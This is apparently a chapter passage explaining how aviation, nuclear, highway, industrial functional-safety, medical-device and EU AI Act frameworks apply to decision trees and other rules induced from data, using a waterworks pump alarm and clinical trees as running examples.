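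A handwritten program would have a requirement behind every rule, and an induced tree could reach level A if its rules did too. A developer who can't supply those requirements has few alternatives. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. The Concept Paper proposes lowering the level by one if an AI system clearly makes flying safer overall, but not for the most catastrophic failures. This might lower a level B function to C. It is unclear whether ED-324 would then apply, because the draft bases its limit on the original hazard assessment.

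## Standards for industry, medicine and other high-risk uses

Outside aviation, no widely used standard specifically covers induced rules. An assessor has to combine guidance for expert systems, general standards for safety electronics, medical device law and the EU AI Act. These sources differ on whether it matters that the rules came from data.

### Two American guides from 1995

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (NUREG/CR-6316) fills eight volumes. The project team compared 153 techniques for checking conventional software with 52 types of defect. They found that the techniques worked well for every part of an expert system except the knowledge base, which contains the rules and needed additional methods.

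A user first puts the system in one of three classes, according to its complexity and how much depends on it working correctly. Class 1 is the most stringent. The user then chooses one of 16 packages of methods based on the class, the stage of development and the component to be tested, according to the Electric Power Research Institute, which funded the work jointly with the regulator. Each package lists the methods in order, the qualifications reviewers need, and the criteria for accepting, conditionally accepting or rejecting the system.

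The last step is to run realistic scenarios on the finished system. In their volume on scenarios, Mirsky, Hayes and Miller collected 39 examples from the nuclear industry and found no standard for how many to run. Most developers had used between 10 and 70. Mirsky and colleagues rank the sources of scenarios by how closely they represent a real plant. Measurements from operating reactors come first, followed by experimental facilities, textbook solutions, other validated software and the cases that licensing rules prescribe.

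One scenario-based method was applied to a program that helps reactor operators choose emergency procedures. The method called for at least 12 to 20 scenarios, and six suitable events were found at real plants, including a partial failure to shut down at Browns Ferry. These scenarios are hand-picked demonstrations, so an assessor shouldn't use them to estimate an error rate.

Mirsky and colleagues state that the scenarios work regardless of a system's "method of development", so they suit induced rules as well as handwritten ones. The project summary also extends the guidelines to neural networks and genetic algorithms, whose behaviour nobody writes line by line. Some methods for checking the knowledge base are harder to apply to induced rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a three-day experiment in which 20 people looked for problems in two real nuclear knowledge bases. Some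 of their methods involved tracing requirements to individual rules, which is impossible if the rules have no underlying requirements. Direct inspection, the other approach in the experiment, still works.

The second guide is the Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995), a draft for highway engineers. Before publishing it, the team tried the handbook's methods with pen and paper on a pavement-maintenance system of 327 rules and found programming errors that neither the developers nor the users knew about.

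The handbook grades the checking by complexity and by the consequences of failure:

| Complexity | Death or injury | Large financial loss | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very complex | III | III | II |
| Medium | III | II | I |
| Simple | III | II | I |

At level I the developers check their own work. At level II two other members of the organization join them, and at level III a separate team does the checking. Even a simple system needs level III if someone could be hurt. This suits induced rules, because a small decision tree can be as dangerous as a large one.

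The handbook's most useful idea for induced rules is the critical case, a range of inputs for which a wrong output would be unacceptable. Engineers ask experts to describe these cases in their own words, because the rule base may lack an attribute that the experts need to recognize the danger. They interview more experts until no one adds a new case. They then translate each case into the language of the rules, and engineers who didn't build the system check the translation.

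The handbook unintentionally shows why that last check is worthwhile with its own example, a small program that gives investment advice. In the plain-English version of its rules, a client has no discretionary income if their savings are $3,000 or less, or if they own neither a boat nor a luxury car. The version in the rule language CLIPS requires both conditions, so the program makes no decision about discretionary income for a client with $10,000 in savings but no boat or luxury car. If that client also buys lottery tickets, which the program treats as a sign of high risk tolerance, it gives no investment advice, although its specification requires advice in every case. The program uses five facts that can each be reduced to yes or no, and a check for gaps would immediately find that 12 of the 32 combinations produce no advice.

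The handbook fits induced rules less well in other respects. It defines an expert system as a representation of an expert's experience, knowledge and reasoning, and advises against starting a project without a committed expert. A project that induces rules from outcomes may have no such expert. The developer can still recruit experts to write the critical cases, which would supply requirements from a source other than the training data.

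### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as a controller that shuts down a boiler. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on such systems working correctly. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. For a function needed at most once a year, the chance of failure when needed must be below 1 in 10 at SIL 1 and below 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. For functions needed more often, the standard limits failures per hour instead.

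The waterworks' alarm has to act about twice a year, so the hourly scale applies. The owner's limit of one missed overheating in a century works out to about 1.1 per million hours. SIL 1 covers rates from one to ten per million hours, so the alarm would be at SIL 1, just short of SIL 2.

That matters because the 2010 edition has an entry for AI in its tables of software techniques. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1, and at SIL 1 it neither recommends AI nor advises against it. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, but a developer who uses such a technique has to justify it during safety planning and agree the justification with the assessor.

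The entry is also narrower than the summary suggests. It refers to "artificial intelligence – fault correction", meaning a system that reasons about faults while it runs and chooses how to respond. A fixed tree does neither, so an assessor who cited the entry against a pump tree would probably be misapplying it. The stronger objection is that, under other parts of the standard, developers should specify the software's safety requirements and then derive the design and tests from them.

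### New guidance, and where an induced tree fits

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, was the first international report on this problem. It acknowledges that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. As a technical report, it contains information and advice but no requirements.

TR 5469 distinguishes three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects equipment under AI control, and AI that engineers use to design a safety function. An induced tree belongs to the first if the tree itself counts as AI, and to the third if only the learner does, since engineers then used AI during design and installed ordinary code. The hazard is the same either way, so the classification shouldn't reduce the evidence required.

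The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing standards. Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but other methods can establish the properties that safety requires. For class III, no such methods are known. A tree whose every rule implements a written requirement should qualify as class I. A tree that reviewers can trace only to its examples fits better in class II, because they can check every leaf but cannot follow the usual path from requirement to code. A large ensemble may be class II if a solver can prove the critical requirements. Otherwise it is closer to class III.

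For technology outside class I, developers choose the properties they need and set acceptance criteria for three stages: collecting data, inducing knowledge from it, and producing outputs. The report's introduction explains why inducing knowledge is difficult. Engineers can show that a model is transparent and reasonably complete if they understand the science that connects inputs to outputs, but otherwise the model may be neither. An induced tree can be fully transparent but still incomplete, as the shuttle-landing tree was.

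Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learned parts of safety-critical systems.

The TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to turn the advice into requirements. The German standards body DIN describes the first part as a document to use alongside existing functional safety standards (*Artificial intelligence*). BSI, the British body, says the series applies to all types of AI, with extra detail on machine learning. The series is still in preparation. According to ISO/IEC, comments on a draft of the third part, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026.

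The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this series. Under one draft part that BSI put out for comment, IEC 61508 alone covers class I software, while class II also requires TS 22440. The draft software part, also from BSI, mentions class III but doesn't make clear what developers of class III software would have to do. According to IEC, the software part also has clearer requirements on formal methods throughout development, which should help a developer who has proofs for every leaf.

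According to the IEC, the new software part reached the final approval stage on 1 June 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027. Until then, developers have to work with the 2010 edition.

A simpler option for many industrial uses is to keep the induced rules out of the safety function. The waterworks could fit a thermal switch that stops the pump at 90 degrees regardless of the rules' output. The SIL requirement would then apply to the switch, and the induced alarm would give an earlier warning that saves bearings and avoids interruptions. This works when a simple device can detect the danger in time. It wouldn't help with head injuries, because no switch can detect the bleeding.

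### A safety case for an induced rule base

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear, rail and defence authorities have long asked for safety cases. They suit new technology because the developer can argue from the available evidence instead of following a fixed list of methods.

In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a six-stage method for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. Developers first define what the component does within the larger system, then turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component. The remaining stages cover data, learning, verification and deployment. If a problem appears at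 any stage, developers revise the earlier ones.

Two AMLAS requirements suit induced rules particularly well. Data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and developers must justify how they define each of these terms for their problem. Verification must also use data that the development team hasn't seen.

Here is a skeleton for the waterworks alarm. The overall claim is that, for the stated pumps and conditions, the rules stay within the owner's limits on missed failures and false alarms. The last column lists defeaters, facts that would make the claim unsafe to rely on even if all the evidence is genuine.

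| Stage | Claim | Supporting evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An operator who gets a correct alarm can prevent damage | Hazard analysis and timed drills with the standby pump | Nobody is on duty at night, or the standby pump is under repair |
| Requirements | The two error limits and the upper temperature limit make the pump safe enough | Bearing design data, sensor error and failure history | Someone took the temperature limit from the training records |
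| Data | The examples represent the pumps and conditions in use | Counts for each combination of conditions, and an independent check of the labels | Technicians replaced doubtful bearings before anyone knew if they would fail |
| Learning | The developer had good grounds for choosing this rule base | A repeatable derivation, stability tests and expert review | An equally accurate tree gives the opposite decision for a dangerous combination |
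| Verification | The rules meet the requirements | A proof for each leaf, and 598 unseen failing bearings without a miss | The 598 readings came from a few pumps, or developers saw them before finishing the rules |
| Installation | The rules work in the plant as they did in the tests | A comparison with the verified tree, dead-sensor tests and a silent trial | The owner fits a new make of sensor, or operators start ignoring the alarm |

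The table does not require a human reason for every threshold. The learning claim is about why the developer chose this rule base, and comparisons with other trees can justify that choice. An assessor can therefore accept an opaque derivation, but the argument then depends more on the data and verification claims. If the developer has only 60 failing bearings instead of 598, a bearing engineer's reasons could partly make up for the shortage, but a second run of the learner could not.

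The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want the system approved, and may collect only evidence in its favour. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that its safety case had been little more than a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The column of defeaters partly addresses this problem, especially if someone outside the project writes it. The developer then has to answer each defeater or state that it remains a risk.

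AMLAS also leaves its users to decide how many examples make a dataset complete and how low a miss rate must be. Two teams could therefore follow every step and arrive at very different standards of evidence.

### When a readable rule is a medical device in America

American law treats readability as a reason for less regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a medical decision is not a device if it meets four conditions:

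1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns from measuring instruments.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

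Suppose a hospital has a decision tree that recommends home or hospital treatment for pneumonia, using the patient's age, illnesses and a few laboratory results. This tree can easily meet the first three conditions. A tree that continuously reads a heart trace fails the first condition, even if it has only four leaves.

The fourth condition requires more than showing the rule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers explain the logic in plain language, describe the data behind it and the validation results, and point out missing or unexpected inputs. For the pneumonia tree, a doctor would learn from the description of the data that every patient had been treated in hospital, which is the fact needed to reject the asthma rule.

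The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026. The 2022 version had suggested that software should offer a list of options, since doctors might automatically follow a single recommendation. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps developers of decision trees, which usually give one answer. Software for time-critical decisions still has difficulty qualifying, because a doctor who must act at once has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance doesn't bind courts or change the four conditions in the Act.

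An exempt rule base may reach patients without the FDA seeing its test results. This is a weakness because the law relies on doctors to catch errors, and the experiments on pricing flats suggest that being able to read a model doesn't reliably help people do that. A hospital shouldn't treat the exemption as evidence that a rule is safe.

### Planned changes to a medical device

If the rules are a device, the developer usually needs FDA authorization to sell them and may need it again for significant changes. A predetermined change control plan avoids some repeat applications. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

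- a description of the changes the developer intends to make;
- the method for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan with the device, the developer can make those changes without a new application, as long as they follow the plan.

Such a plan is easier to write for a tree's thresholds than for its structure. A developer might propose to recalculate four thresholds every year, change each by no more than a stated amount, and release the updated tree only if it passes a test on new patients from several hospitals. Reviewers can work out in advance every decision that could change. If the plan allowed the learner to grow an entirely new tree, nobody could list the possible changes beforehand, as in the example of the hot, steady bearings, so a developer who needs a new tree should expect to submit a new application.

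Exceptions in a ripple-down rule base fall between these. The developer can't predict the next exception, but the plan could limit what any exception may do. For instance, it could allow exceptions only to move patients from "home" to "hospital", so that a wrong exception could only cause an unnecessary admission.

### European medical device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software with a medical purpose for individual patients is generally a device, whether people wrote its rules or a learning algorithm induced them. Under Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

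Software that helps doctors decide which children need a head scan could be in class III under that wording, because a missed bleed can kill. Under official guidance, the class also depends on how much the software influences the decision, which could put it in class IIb. In either class, an independent organization called a notified body has to assess it. The same checklist used on paper needs no such assessment, although the rule and its errors are identical. This difference makes some sense, because software can add its own faults, such as reading a blank box as "no".

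The developer needs clinical evidence that the software works for its intended patients and must monitor it after release. Readable rules help with the technical documentation but do not lower the software's risk class. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation to relax Rule 11 and change how the AI Act applies to medical devices.

### Why the EU AI Act depends on who made the rules

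The EU AI Act (2024) defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. An explanatory passage excludes systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A pump alarm whose rules an engineer wrote by hand is therefore outside the Act.

An induced alarm falls within the AI Act's definition of an AI system, even though the installed tree only compares numbers. The Commission explained in its February 2025 guidelines that inference can also take place while developers build the system, and the Act lists machine learning as one of the techniques that enable it. Legal status therefore depends on how the rules were produced as well as on what the program does. Two programs with identical code could have different legal status if an engineer chose the threshold of 83.5 degrees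 in one and ID3 chose it in the other.

One reason to treat handwritten rules differently from machine-learned ones is that an engineer who picks a threshold can answer for it, unlike a learning algorithm. This reason is weaker when the engineer has no better basis for the threshold than the algorithm does, since the law doesn't require handwritten rules to be good.

Some cases are unclear. If an expert writes seven rules and a learner adjusts one threshold, people no longer defined the rules "solely". But the guidelines exclude some very simple statistical predictions, so a threshold set at the average of past readings might still be outside the Act. An expert system with a reasoning engine can count as AI even if people wrote all its rules, and the guidelines give early medical diagnosis systems as an example. A developer has a good argument that people defined the result if they rewrite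 an induced tree from proper requirements and justify each rule, but not if they only retype the tree.

### High-risk uses and their dates

The Act matters mainly for high-risk uses, and an AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to products such as machinery, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to assess the product. A learned shutdown system for a boiler or a class IIb diagnostic tree could qualify. The Act treats aircraft separately, so EASA is writing its own proposals.

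The other is a list of uses, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, systems that prioritize emergency patients, and some uses in policing, employment, education, migration and credit. The Act gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component, so the waterworks' pump alarm would probably qualify if the supply's safety depended on it, but probably not if it only scheduled maintenance. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow procedural task, but must document the reasons and register the system.

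Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the design, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. This data requirement is the most demanding one for induced rules. The shuttle-landing cases, which have a gap, and the pneumonia records, which include no patients treated at home, would both need attention. The Act doesn't require a reason for each rule.

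The provider of a waterworks alarm carries out the assessment itself, while the notified body that assesses a diagnostic device also considers the AI requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't normally require another assessment. The FDA's change plans are similar.

As adopted, the EU AI Act applied its high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards developers need were not ready. Many published timetables still give the original dates, so it is better for developers to check the current consolidated text of the Act for the binding date.

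### The demands compared

| Framework | What decides the rigour | What the developer of induced rules has to show | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUREG/CR-6316 (1995) | Complexity and required integrity | Results from a set package of methods, then realistic scenarios | A review team |
| Highway handbook (1995 draft) | Complexity and consequences of failure | Correct decisions in critical cases that experts have approved | A separate team, if anyone could be hurt |
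| IEC 61508 (2010) | SIL | Software developed and tested from safety requirements | A safety assessor, more independent at higher SILs |
| TS 22440 (draft) | Class of technology, alongside the SIL | Acceptance criteria for data, induction and outputs | As for IEC 61508 |
| AMLAS (2021) | The system's hazards | An argument with evidence at all six stages | Whoever has to accept the safety case |
| US device law | Intended use and risk | A basis that doctors can review, or evidence for authorization | The FDA, if the software is a device |
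| EU device law | Harm from a wrong decision | Clinical evidence and monitoring after release | A notified body, from class IIa upwards |
| EU AI Act | The use | Good data, documentation, logs, oversight and accuracy | The provider or a notified body, depending on the use |

Several standards and laws can apply to the same rules. A European waterworks that relied on an alarm based on machine-induced rules to protect its supply might need to meet IEC 61508 for the protective function and the AI Act for the rules themselves. One safety case could hold most of the evidence for both, but the developer would have to add what only one of them requires, such as the SIL calculation for IEC 61508 and the logs for the AI Act.
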